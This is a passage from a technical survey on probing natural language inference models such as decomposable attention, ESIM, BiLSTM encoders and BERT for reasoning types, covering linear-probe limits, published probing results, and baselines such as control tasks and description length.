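The argument doesn't cover every version of the model or every way of probing it. Intra-sentence attention breaks the symmetry because its weights depend on the distance between words. A researcher can also break it accidentally by concatenating the comparison vectors in sentence order instead of summing them, which gives the probe information about word order that the model discards at its next step.

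### A probe on a sum adds up scores for words

When a vector is a sum over words, a linear probe's score splits into one contribution per word:

score = b + Σᵢ (p · cᵢ) + Σⱼ (q · dⱼ)

where p and q are the probe's weights for v₁ and v₂. A probe of this kind works best when one word and its aligned phrase are enough to reveal the type. An unmatched "not" or an "every" aligned with "some" can make a large contribution by itself. World knowledge is harder, because the need for it often lies in how several ordinary words fit together.

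The score also depends on sentence length. Suppose "not" adds 2 to a negation probe's score, every other word subtracts 0.1, and b is 0. A 12-word pair with one "not" scores 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, so the probe classifies it as negation. A 36-word pair with one "not" scores 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so the probe incorrectly classifies it as not containing negation.

In decomposable attention, longer premises also make v₁ larger. G replaces negative outputs with zero, so adding a word to the premise can only raise the coordinates of v₁ or leave them unchanged. A probe can therefore pick up length easily, and length is informative about the label in MultiNLI. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, 42% of the development pairs with sentences of more than 20 words were entailments, compared with about 35% overall. A classifier given only the two sentence lengths would show how much of a probe's score length could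 explain.

ESIM pools by average and maximum because Chen and colleagues suspected that sums were too sensitive to sentence length. Replacing these with sums lowered its SNLI accuracy from 88.0% to 87.1%. In the vector a probe reads, however, an average dilutes the effect of a single "not" in a long sentence. A maximum avoids this, but a coordinate that responds to "not" may have the same value for one negation as for two.

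A probe on an averaged BiLSTM vector also adds up contributions from individual words, but each word's state reflects the rest of the sentence, so the contribution at "flowers" can depend on a "not" several words earlier. In decomposable attention, that contribution can depend on a "not" only if the "not" is in the other sentence and receives some of the attention.

This limit affects Geiger and colleagues' pairs about plants and flowers, where the label depends on which word is broader and on whether "not" is present. At the position of "flowers", G can compare the word with "plants" and record the relation, but "not" contributes at another position. A linear probe on the sums could find each fact, but it could not use "not" to reverse the relation, because it can only add the two contributions. H can combine them because it has hidden layers. A probe for the label should therefore do much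 better inside H than on v₁ and v₂, though any information about "not" that enters through the attention weights could narrow the gap.

### Relations between separately encoded sentences

A similar limit applies to BiLSTM encoders when the probe takes u and v side by side. Its score is then one number from the premise plus one from the hypothesis, plus a constant. Suppose the property of interest is whether exactly one of the two sentences is negated. This is an exclusive-or relation, since it holds when either sentence is negated but not when both are. In this invented example, each sentence vector has a single coordinate, 1 for a negated sentence and −1 otherwise:

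| Premise | Hypothesis | u | v | u − v | u ∗ v | Exactly one negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurie visited Nephi | Laurie visited Nephi | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Laurie visited Nephi | Laurie didn't visit Nephi | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | yes |
| Laurie didn't visit Nephi | Laurie visited Nephi | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | yes |
| Laurie didn't visit Nephi | Laurie didn't visit Nephi | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

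A linear probe on u and v has the score pu + qv + b, which should be positive in the "yes" rows and negative in the "no" rows. The scores are −p + q + b and p − q + b in the two "yes" rows, and −p − q + b and p + q + b in the two "no" rows. Each pair adds up to 2b, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights classifies all four rows correctly. The best linear probe gets three of them right.

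Longer vectors do not help, because the four rows combine the same two premises with the same two hypotheses, so the two sums are equal whatever vectors the encoder produces. The product solves the problem, since it is −1 in the "yes" rows and 1 in the "no" rows. The absolute difference that Conneau and colleagues used also works, with values of 0, 2, 2 and 0.

Adding the plain difference doesn't let a linear probe compute anything new, because the probe can already compute the difference from u and v. Mou and colleagues made the same point about their own model, but found that including the difference still raised its SNLI accuracy from 79.3% to 81.6%. They concluded that the extra feature made the network easier to train. Adding the product as well raised accuracy to 82.1%.

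The product also does not guarantee success with real vectors, because it multiplies only matching coordinates. If an encoder represents negation as the sum of two coordinates, multiplying the premise's sum by the hypothesis's sum produces terms that pair the first coordinate of one vector with the second coordinate of the other, and m does not contain those terms. Even an untrained model's m contains products, so a probe's success on m does not show that the encoder learned to relate the two sentences.

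Whether this limit matters for a given reasoning type depends on how the annotators applied the category. If they ticked "negation" whenever either sentence contained "not", a probe on u and v could succeed by adding evidence from both. TaxiNLI applies the label only when the reader needs the negation to reach the answer. When both sentences contain the same "not", the answer often depends on something else, which makes the type closer to an exclusive-or. A probe on u and v could then fail even though the model's own classifier, which has a hidden layer, computes the relation.

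Decomposable attention has an advantage here because G compares words from both sentences before the model sums the comparison vectors. If a "not" in one sentence has no counterpart in the other, G can record this in a single comparison vector, and a linear probe on the sums can find it. Decomposable attention may therefore give the better probe score for negation even though it ignores word order, while the BiLSTM may do better on reasoning types that depend on order.

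### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

Suppose a probe for quantifiers scores 80% on decomposable attention and 88% on a BiLSTM encoder. The BiLSTM may represent quantifiers better, but at least three other differences could produce the gap.

One is vector size, which in the published versions is 400 numbers for v₁ and v₂ together, 2,400 for ESIM's pooled vector, and 16,384 for the combined vector in Conneau and colleagues' largest models. A linear boundary separates classes more easily in more dimensions. Conneau and colleagues gave this as one reason why, for almost all their encoders, larger sentence vectors did better when they trained linear classifiers for other tasks. Accuracy on SNLI itself stayed about the same. They attributed this difference to the larger encoders retaining information that was irrelevant to entailment but useful for other tasks, which amounts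 to incidental encoding.

The models also differ in how they train their word vectors. All three start from GloVe vectors, which are derived from large amounts of text by a standard method. Parikh and colleagues kept the vectors fixed but trained a projection of them, Conneau and colleagues kept them entirely fixed, and Chen and colleagues let training change them. The word vectors alone can account for much of a probe's score. Conneau and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict entailment labels on SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. Averaging the word vectors in each sentence gave 78.6%. A BiLSTM with max pooling, given good word vectors but left untrained, reached 83.4%. Training the same encoder for entailment on SNLI raised the score by only 2.9 points, to 86.3%. Part of the gap between the average and the untrained BiLSTM is due to size, since the averaged vectors are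 much smaller.

The third difference is that the sums v₁ and v₂ come after the model has compared the sentences, whereas u and v come before. A probe for a relation between the sentences therefore has an obvious advantage on the sums, even though both pairs have one vector for each sentence. The combined vector m is a closer match to the sums, although it still comes before any trained layer has processed the two sentences together.

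A fairer comparison would use, for each probe, a baseline with the same vector size, word vectors and location, such as the same network before training. The gain over that baseline is better evidence of what each model learned than the raw score is.

### How the models behave

No published study appears to have probed decomposable attention for reasoning types. Probing studies of models from this generation have mostly examined sentence encoders. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, for example, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a model uses the information that probes find in its sentence vectors. The predictions about decomposable attention can still be checked against its output labels, because information missing from the sums cannot affect those labels.

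Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, tested seven SNLI-trained models on pairs of sentences that contain the same words. They made 971 pairs by swapping the premise's subject and object to form the hypothesis, and another 1,783 by adding the same adjective to one noun in the premise and to a different noun in the hypothesis. People mostly judged the swapped pairs to be contradictions (84%) and the adjective pairs to be neutral (88%). The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labelled as entailment.

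| Model | Subject and object swapped | Adjective moved |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BiLSTM encoder with max pooling | 92.5% | 95.2% |
| ESIM | 96.4% | 85.6% |
| People | 2% | 10% |

Decomposable attention ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish a sentence paired with its reordered version from the same sentence paired with itself. It almost always answers "entailment" when the two sentences are identical, so it gives the same answer when one is reordered. ESIM and the BiLSTM encoder could in principle have distinguished the two kinds of pairs, but they rarely did.

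Nie and colleagues then examined how much word order matters on ordinary test data. Training ESIM on shuffled sentences lowered its SNLI accuracy only from 88.2% to 86.8%. Replacing its recurrent layers with ones that ignore order lowered it to 82.4%, while the same change lowered the BiLSTM encoder's accuracy by only 1.5 points. For most natural pairs, the words alone are evidently enough to predict the label. The same seems likely to be true of reasoning types. If it is, a high probe score on natural pairs is weak evidence that a model represents anything beyond those words.

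To find sentence pairs where words are not enough, they trained a simple classifier on individual words and word pairs. They then selected the 999 SNLI development pairs where it gave a wrong label a probability of at least 70%. ESIM scored 55.3% on these, while its version without recurrent layers scored 40.5%, below the 43.3% for always guessing the most common label. ESIM therefore uses some information about order or structure, at least on these pairs. Researchers could select test pairs for a reasoning-type probe in the same way, by keeping those where a word-based classifier confidently predicts the wrong type.

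McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, changed the training data. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs from 30 templates, and every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the templates. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". After training on MultiNLI, decomposable attention and ESIM correctly classified 99% and 98% of the entailments in the templates that rearrange words, but both correctly classified only 1% of the non-entailments in those templates.

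These two scores of 1% have different causes, as McCoy and colleagues showed by adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data. ESIM's accuracy on the rearranged non-entailments rose to 100%, while decomposable attention reached only 26%. Many of these pairs have a counterpart with the same words and the opposite label. "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators" but not "The senators helped the managers", and decomposable attention has to assign both hypotheses the same label. The added pairs also lowered decomposable attention's MultiNLI accuracy from 72.4% to 66.0%, whereas ESIM's rose slightly.

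But decomposable attention scored 100% on the non-entailments in another group of templates, where the premise contains a clause that need not be true. In these templates, one word usually reveals the answer. For instance, "Probably the lawyers resigned" does not entail that they resigned, but "Certainly the lawyers resigned" does. The formulas predict this success for a model that adds up evidence from individual words.

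Even the 26% may not reflect any sensitivity to word order. In HANS, the only pairs whose two sentences contain exactly the same words are those with subject and object swapped, and they are all non-entailments. The model could learn to recognise them because no word is added or missing. When McCoy and colleagues left the swapped pairs out of the added training data, decomposable attention scored 1% on them and ESIM scored 100%. But ESIM's score probably overstates its sensitivity to word order. In the same experiment, it labelled 77% of the entailments from another omitted template as non-entailments, so it may have scored well on the swapped pairs partly by answering "non-entailment" more often whenever the words overlap.

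A model can therefore fail HANS even though its vectors contain the information needed to pass. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delbari and Pilehvar, 2025) found evidence of this in transformers. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, was right on only 32.4% of HANS's non-entailments, but a linear classifier on its final vectors separated entailments from non-entailments with 95.6% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy with shuffled labels was 56%, so fitting to chance patterns explains little of the result. A more serious concern is that each of the 30 sentence templates has a single label, so the classifier could have succeeded by recognising the templates, without any representation of who did what to whom.

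## What probes have recovered from trained entailment models

Most published evidence on what entailment models encode comes from five studies that appeared between 2018 and 2022. Only two trained a linear classifier directly on the frozen vectors of an entailment model. The others used larger classifiers, retrained the model, or worked mainly with models that had not yet learned the task. One study probed for properties of single sentences, two measured entailment accuracy on pairs of a known reasoning type, and two looked for intermediate variables. None trained a probe to predict a pair's reasoning type.

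### Properties of single sentences

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, built ten tests of what a sentence vector retains. Each test has 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences from a collection of books, with the classes equally common. One of their encoders was a BiLSTM with max pooling, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together. They froze it and trained a network with one hidden layer to predict each property from the sentence vectors. They then repeated the tests with logistic regression, a linear probe. The linear scores were within about three points of the network's on every test except sentence length, so a hidden layer adds little for properties of this kind.

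The table gives the linear probe results in per cent. The comparison columns give results for an average of the sentence's word vectors, the same BiLSTM with random weights, and the same BiLSTM trained to translate English into French.

| Property of the sentence | Majority rate | Averaged word vectors | Untrained | Trained on entailment | Trained on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six bands | 20.0 | 54.8 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 79.3 |
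| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 58.3 |
| Depth of its parse tree | 17.9 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 38.5 | 45.7 |
| Sequence of its largest phrases | 5.0 | 63.1 | 68.8 | 67.9 | 80.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.3 | 63.8 | 71.2 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
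| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 78.5 | 86.3 |
| One noun or verb replaced | 50.0 | 50.3 | 73.0 | 59.5 | 69.9 |
| Order of two clauses reversed | 50.0 | 52.7 | 69.1 | 64.9 | 71.8 |

Probes on the entailment model beat the majority rate on all ten properties, but training on entailment made every property harder to decode than it was from the untrained encoder. The largest drop was in detecting whether a word had been replaced. But the same training raised accuracy on SICK's entailment labels from 80.8% to 84.5%, so it made the vectors more useful for inference in a way that the ten probes did not measure.

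This pattern depends on the architecture. When Conneau and colleagues kept the BiLSTM's last states instead of the maximum, entailment training improved the linear scores on six of the ten tests. With a convolutional encoder, which combines neighbouring words through a stack of filters, it improved nine. The untrained convolutional encoder started much lower, at 47.5% on the sequence of phrases compared with 68.8% for the max-pooled BiLSTM. A property can therefore look "learned" in one entailment model and "lost" in another trained on the same data, largely because the networks scored differently before training.

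Encoders trained on entailment preserved the identity of individual words far better than those trained on translation (87.3% against 58.3%). This fits the evidence that the words alone are enough to label most natural entailment pairs. Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 encoders and found that those that did better on this word test also tended to do better on all the practical tasks they tried, including SICK.

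Tense is the property closest to a reasoning type, but the probe's 86% score on it is weak evidence of temporal reasoning. Averaged word vectors scored slightly higher. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can succeed without finding the main verb. A vector that records the past tense also does not necessarily help a model infer that someone who was at the shop from 8 to 10 was there at 9:30.

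### Accuracy on pairs of a known type

*Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) tests reasoning types more directly by converting annotations from other tasks into entailment pairs, a method it calls recasting. One source dataset marks whether each event in a sentence happened. In "I'll need to ponder", for example, the pondering has not happened. Recasting uses this sentence as the premise and generates two hypotheses from a template. The premise does not entail "The pondering happened", but it does entail "The pondering did not happen".

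The Diverse NLI Collection has 570,459 pairs from 13 datasets, with two labels instead of three. It covers seven phenomena: whether events happened, types of named entity, pronouns, inferences from verbs and their grammar, puns, relations between entities, and sentiment. Named entities account for 56% of the pairs, while only 464 concern pronouns.

Poliak and colleagues tested InferSent, the 2017 BiLSTM model with max pooling. As a baseline, they trained a version that received only the hypothesis, so it could not draw inferences from the premise. This baseline did well on several groups of pairs, including one about named entities, where it scored 91.5% against the full model's 92.5%. A name alone can indicate the answer. "Hong Kong", for example, appears 130 times in the training pairs and is always a location. The gap was widest on event pairs, where the baseline scored 69.1% and the full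 model 83.1%. On relations between entities, the baseline outperformed the full model.

Although the collection is meant for evaluating sentence representations, none of these experiments is a probe in the usual sense, which would require freezing the encoder and training a new classifier on its vectors. In one condition, Poliak and colleagues trained InferSent on MultiNLI and tested it on the recast pairs without further training. In another, they continued training the whole model, including the encoder, on the recast pairs.

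The unchanged MultiNLI model scored 53.0% on named entities, 54.9% on events and 56.0% on puns, where guessing gives 50%. After retraining, it scored 92.4%, 83.0% and 92.5%. Neither set of scores shows whether the original vectors contained the information, because the original classifier wasn't trained to handle hypotheses like "Kim heard a pun", and the retrained model could have learned the information during retraining. On events, a model trained from scratch did just as well as one first trained on MultiNLI. On puns, training from scratch gave only 60.4%, so MultiNLI helped, though possibly only by providing better starting weights for a small dataset.

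In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) froze the encoder. They studied function words, the small grammatical words such as "not", "some" and "under", using nine test sets totalling 3,544 examples. In four sets, the task is to judge whether a single sentence sounds natural. For the other five, they altered MultiNLI pairs and had people relabel them. In the negation set, "This is a common problem" entails "This is not an uncommon issue we are facing", but adding "not" to the premise removes the entailment.

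Kim and colleagues trained a two-layer BiLSTM encoder on one of seven tasks, including entailment. The probe they placed on top of it was far from linear. For the five sets of pairs, it included attention between the two sentences, a second BiLSTM and a classifier with a hidden layer. They trained the whole probe on MultiNLI and applied it to the altered pairs without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the untrained column averages five encoders with different random weights.

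| Type | Pairs | Majority rate | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained on entailment | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 591 | 40 | 54 | 59 | 80 |
| Prepositions | 358 | 37 | 46 | 50 | 77 |
| Quantifiers | 323 | 48 | 61 | 65 | 87 |
| Spatial | 157 | 46 | 56 | 62 | 86 |
| Comparatives | 89 | 49 | 51 | 53 | 85 |

Entailment training helped slightly on all five reasoning types. The gain was nine pairs on spatial reasoning and about two on comparatives, where changing the random weights alone moved the score by a couple of points.

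Negation is the best-supported case, though only for the word "not". Kim and colleagues separated pairs negated with "not" from those negated with an antonym, such as "dirty" for "clean". On the pairs with "not", the entailment-trained encoder scored 53%, the untrained one scored 43%, and none of the encoders trained on the other six tasks exceeded 42%. On the antonym pairs, the entailment-trained and untrained encoders both scored 65%. Training on entailment seems to have taught the encoder something about "not" that did not carry over to opposites in general.

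The network on top of the encoder also makes these scores hard to interpret. It reached 73.8% on MultiNLI itself with an untrained encoder and 75.6% with the encoder trained for entailment, so it evidently accounted for nearly all of the accuracy. The entailment-trained encoder had a further advantage because it was trained on the same pairs that the upper network learned from.

Both studies measure whether a system labels pairs of a given type correctly. A model can do that without representing the types as distinct, and it could separate the types perfectly but still mislabel the pairs.

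### Word alignments and conflicting phrases

Symbolic inference systems, which derive entailments by explicit rules, need certain facts before they can apply a rule, such as which words of the hypothesis correspond to which words of the premise and which phrases conflict. Chen and Gao (2022), in *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models*, turned seven such requirements into probing tasks. They probed frozen versions of BERT and RoBERTa, in two sizes each, and of DeBERTa, a later transformer. For most of the tasks, these models had been trained only on general text, not entailment data.

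Chen and Gao compared a linear classifier with one that had a hidden layer. Both received their input through a trained layer that condensed each phrase into a vector, so even the linear version was slightly more powerful than a plain linear probe. The choice mattered a great deal:

| Task | Classifier | BERT and RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match "saxophone", not "man", with "instrument" | Linear | 56–66% | 84% |
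| | Hidden layer | 87–89% | 91% |
| Find the phrases that contradict each other | Linear | 48–59% | 79% |
| | Hidden layer | 91–93% | 93% |

Chen and Gao conclude that linear classifiers underestimate how much semantic information the vectors contain. They support this with results from the matching task, where the classifier with a hidden layer had higher selectivity than the linear one. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones.

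High selectivity makes it unlikely that the larger classifier memorised the examples. But it doesn't show whether the transformer or the probe computed the match, because a classifier with a hidden layer, unlike a linear one, can compare the two words' vectors itself. The transformer's vectors may already contain the result of such a comparison, since each word's vector also reflects the other sentence, and DeBERTa's linear score suggests that some do. For BERT and RoBERTa, it is safer to conclude only that the vectors contain the information needed to compute the relation.

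Chen and Gao then repeated the three tasks with the worst results, using versions of the same five models trained on MultiNLI. For these versions, they report only the best score found, without separating linear from nonlinear probes. The best scores rose from 63–67% to 76–80% on the task of finding the words in a review that justify a hypothesis such as "Brielle did not like the restaurant". They rose from 69–73% to 81–90% on the task of matching phrases that express the same fact, as when "is a current NBA star" supports "plays in the NBA".

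These gains were measured by comparing a model before and after entailment training, so they are better evidence of what that training added than a single probe score. They are also easy to explain, since finding the part of the premise that supports the hypothesis is close to the entailment task.

The third task tested monotonicity, which is whether a position in a sentence preserves or reverses entailment when a broader word replaces a narrower one. Scores rose only from 50–66% to 58–69%, and by three points or less in four of the five models. Simple baselines, such as ordinary word vectors, scored at most 52%. Chen and Gao suggest that MultiNLI may contain too few relevant examples. The labels could also partly explain the small gains, because an automatic tool produced the training labels, while the test labels built on a hand-checked set.

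### Monotonicity and word relations in NLI-XY

A context is upward monotone when entailment runs from the narrower word to the broader, as in "I ate ___". Adding "not" reverses the direction, as in the plants-and-flowers pairs, and makes the context downward monotone. "Every" also creates a downward context in its first position, but an upward one in its second, as Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*. "Every dog ate raspberries" entails both "Every poodle ate raspberries" and "Every dog ate fruit", so detecting the word "every" is not enough to determine monotonicity.

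In a second paper, *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, the same team (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) made monotonicity a target for probes. Each example in their dataset, NLI-XY, combines a context containing a blank with a pair of words or short phrases, X and Y. The context is labelled upward or downward, and the pair is labelled according to whether X is narrower than Y, broader, or neither. Putting X in the blank gives the premise, and putting Y there gives the hypothesis. Two intermediate variables, the context's direction and the relation between X and Y, together determine the entailment label. The premise entails the hypothesis if the context is upward and X is narrower, or if the context is downward and X is broader.

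The contexts come from two existing collections of monotonicity problems, MED and HELP, and the word pairs mostly from Geiger and colleagues' dataset. Rozanova and colleagues combined them wherever the grammar allowed, even when the result was odd, as in "I did not swim in a person", which entails "I did not swim in an Irishman". They divided the contexts and word pairs into training, development and test sets before combining them, so no context or word pair in the test set appears in training. This means a probe cannot succeed by recognising a context seen in training. Probes are trained on 2,894 examples and tested on 5,356.

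For each example, they took the final-layer vectors of X and Y from a frozen transformer and concatenated them. They then trained 20 linear probes of varying complexity for each variable and reported the accuracy of the one with the highest selectivity. Operators such as "not" and "every" are always in the context, never in the blank, so a probe can learn about them only if the transformer has carried that information into the vectors for "fruit" and "raspberries".

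The NLI-XY study tested three models, each with and without extra training on HELP, a dataset with many downward monotone examples. The HELP contexts used in this training do not overlap with those in NLI-XY. All figures are percentages.

| Model and main training data | Extra training on HELP | Monotonicity probe | Word-relation probe | NLI-XY labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | no | 59 | 84 | 59.0 |
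| | yes | 84 | 76 | 80.7 |
| BART-large, MultiNLI | no | 70 | 64 | 60.6 |
| | yes | 73 | 70 | 79.3 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | no | 73 | 51 | 49.1 |
| | yes | 73 | 51 | 44.8 |

On the test set, always choosing the most common class would score 51% for monotonicity, 40% for the word relation and 60% for the label. The first RoBERTa and BART models therefore do no better on the label than always answering "not entailed".

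Rozanova and colleagues sorted the errors by context and word pair and found that models trained on MultiNLI instead followed the word relation and treated downward contexts as upward. The accuracies of 59.0% and 60.6% in the table are consistent with this. A model that recognised every word relation but treated every context as upward would score 60.2%, because it would correctly label all 2,708 upward test pairs and the 516 downward pairs whose words are unrelated.

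RoBERTa's probe results fit its behaviour. Before the extra training, the word relation was easy to decode, but monotonicity was barely decodable. Afterwards, the probe score for monotonicity rose by 25 points and label accuracy rose by 22. Rozanova and colleagues think this correspondence holds more generally, and suggest that encoding monotonicity clearly is crucial for handling downward contexts.

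The results for the other two models support that view less. BART made nearly the same mistakes as RoBERTa, although a probe could decode monotonicity from BART with 70% accuracy. Extra training raised BART's label accuracy by 19 points, to 79%, but raised the probe's accuracy by only three points, to 73%. A probe of BERT also reached 73%, although BERT labelled fewer than half of the pairs correctly.

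BERT may be failing because its vectors lack information about the word relation, which the probe recovered with only 51% accuracy, or because information about monotonicity is present but doesn't affect its decision, which would make it incidental encoding. A probe's accuracy would be the same either way. The monotonicity probe may also be detecting something simpler, such as a nearby "not". The test contexts are new, but their operators are mostly ordinary words that also occur in the training contexts, and Rozanova and colleagues don't report how the probe did on sentences where one operator creates both upward and downward monotone contexts.

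### How little is known about reasoning types themselves

These studies provide only indirect evidence about the reasoning types in TaxiNLI, and it is strongest for world knowledge and explicit negation. Entailment training made it easier to match phrases that express the same fact, and it improved answers on pairs with "not". The evidence for quantifiers and spatial relations is limited to small improvements in answers, and the closest evidence for temporal reasoning concerns verb tense. Probes could decode monotonicity, which underlies many inferences with negation and quantifiers, only weakly from some of the transformers that did best on standard benchmarks.

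A direct test would train a linear probe on a frozen entailment model's vectors for whole premise-hypothesis pairs to predict whether each pair requires negation, quantifiers, temporal reasoning or world knowledge. No published study appears to report held-out accuracy for such a probe. TaxiNLI plots clusters in the model's layers but reports no classifier trained on them. Sahoo and colleagues probed for reasoning type in a general language model, and accuracy fell to chance once they removed information about the source and format of the questions.

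The Diverse NLI Collection labels each pair with its phenomenon, as the missing experiment requires, but a probe could identify most of these phenomena from the template alone. The phrase "heard a pun" is enough to identify one, and "did not happen" another. TaxiNLI's natural pairs would avoid this problem, but their labels are noisier.

Even a well-designed probe of this kind would show only that the information is present. Its presence is weak evidence that training produced it, as the untrained encoders in Conneau and colleagues' study show, or that the model uses it, as BERT's results on NLI-XY show. Geiger and colleagues wrote that their own probing of BERT could not determine whether the decoded information played a causal role. Recent work on negation often tests for a causal role directly. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of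 the internal vectors of two frozen language models and checked whether the models' entailment answers changed as predicted.

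## Baselines for a probe, and dataset format as a rival explanation

A probe for reasoning type may succeed because the entailment model represents the type. The probe may also have memorised which words go with which answer, or it may be detecting something else in the vectors that correlates with the type, such as the entailment label or the source of the sentences. Standard baselines control fairly well for memorisation but poorly for correlated properties, which are the greater danger for reasoning types.

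### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as the measurement of mutual information, and then prove that on this definition there is little point in doing it. The mutual information between a property T and a vector R is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

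I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the lowest loss, whatever its size, gives the best estimate of H(T | R).

The difficulty is that a model computes R from a sentence S, and no computation can add information about T that S lacked:

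I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

This is the data-processing inequality. If no two sentences have the same vectors, as is practically certain in BERT, the vectors determine the sentence and the two sides of the inequality are equal. A perfect probe would then measure how much the sentence reveals about the property, which is a fact about language, not the model. The equality need not hold for basic decomposable attention, because its sums discard word order.

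Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that real probes are far from perfect. The experiments used large probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, BERT's vectors reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText, which has one fixed vector per word regardless of context, reduced it to 0.39. But BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In theory, BERT should do at least as well in all of them, since a vector that reflects both a word and its context cannot hold less information than the word alone. The shortfall must come from training the probes on limited data, so the results partly reflect how easy the property was to learn. Pimentel and colleagues recommend "ease of extraction" as the proper target for probing, but do not define it.

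Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a definition. An encrypted document and its plain version hold the same mutual information about the document's topic, they point out, yet only one of them is any use to a reader without the key. They therefore fix a family V of functions that the probe may use, such as all linear classifiers, and count only the information that the best function f in that family can extract:

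H_V(T | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(R)[T] over all f in V

where f(R)[T] is the probability that f gives to the correct answer. The usable information is the drop in this quantity when the probe can see R. In the invented example of four pairs about plants and flowers, two numbers determine the entailment label completely, so the mutual information is one bit. The usable information for a linear probe is close to zero. A later layer that multiplied the two numbers could raise it to nearly one bit, and so computation can create usable information even though it cannot create mutual information.

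### Random labels and selectivity

A probe can also get part of its accuracy by memorising. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes' scores on a real task and a control task. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

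They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from BiLSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have come close to its score by memorisation alone. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

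This design depends on words recurring. Premise-hypothesis pairs rarely recur, so if a researcher gives each pair its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out pairs. Accuracy on the control task will be at chance, and selectivity will add no information beyond a comparison with the majority rate. A useful control for reasoning types has to assign labels based on a feature that many pairs share.

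*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether transplanting one of a language model's internal states will succeed. Transplants of states from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes outperformed the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The equivalent control for entailment would shuffle reasoning types among pairs with the same entailment label.

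Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks on the grounds that the ideal probe for random tags is just a lookup table, and that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity is misleading. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper considers the explanation that random tags do not guarantee a task only the probe can solve, because the tag depends on the word and the vectors already identify the word.

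### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, of t₁ labels, costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on:

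L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability assigned by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label that the probe predicts with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a label predicted with probability 0.95 costs 0.07.

Suppose 1,000 pairs each have a yes-or-no label for negation and another for world knowledge. Suppose also that each probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

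| Block | Negation: probability | Bits | World knowledge: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Pairs 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.55 | 86 |
| Pairs 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.70 | 103 |
| Pairs 401–1,000 | 0.95 | 44 | 0.95 | 44 |
| Total | | 207 | | 334 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.) Both probes reach the same final accuracy, so it would not distinguish the properties. But the negation probe needed fewer examples to reach it, and its code is 127 bits shorter.

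A second version of the method charges for the probe's weights directly:

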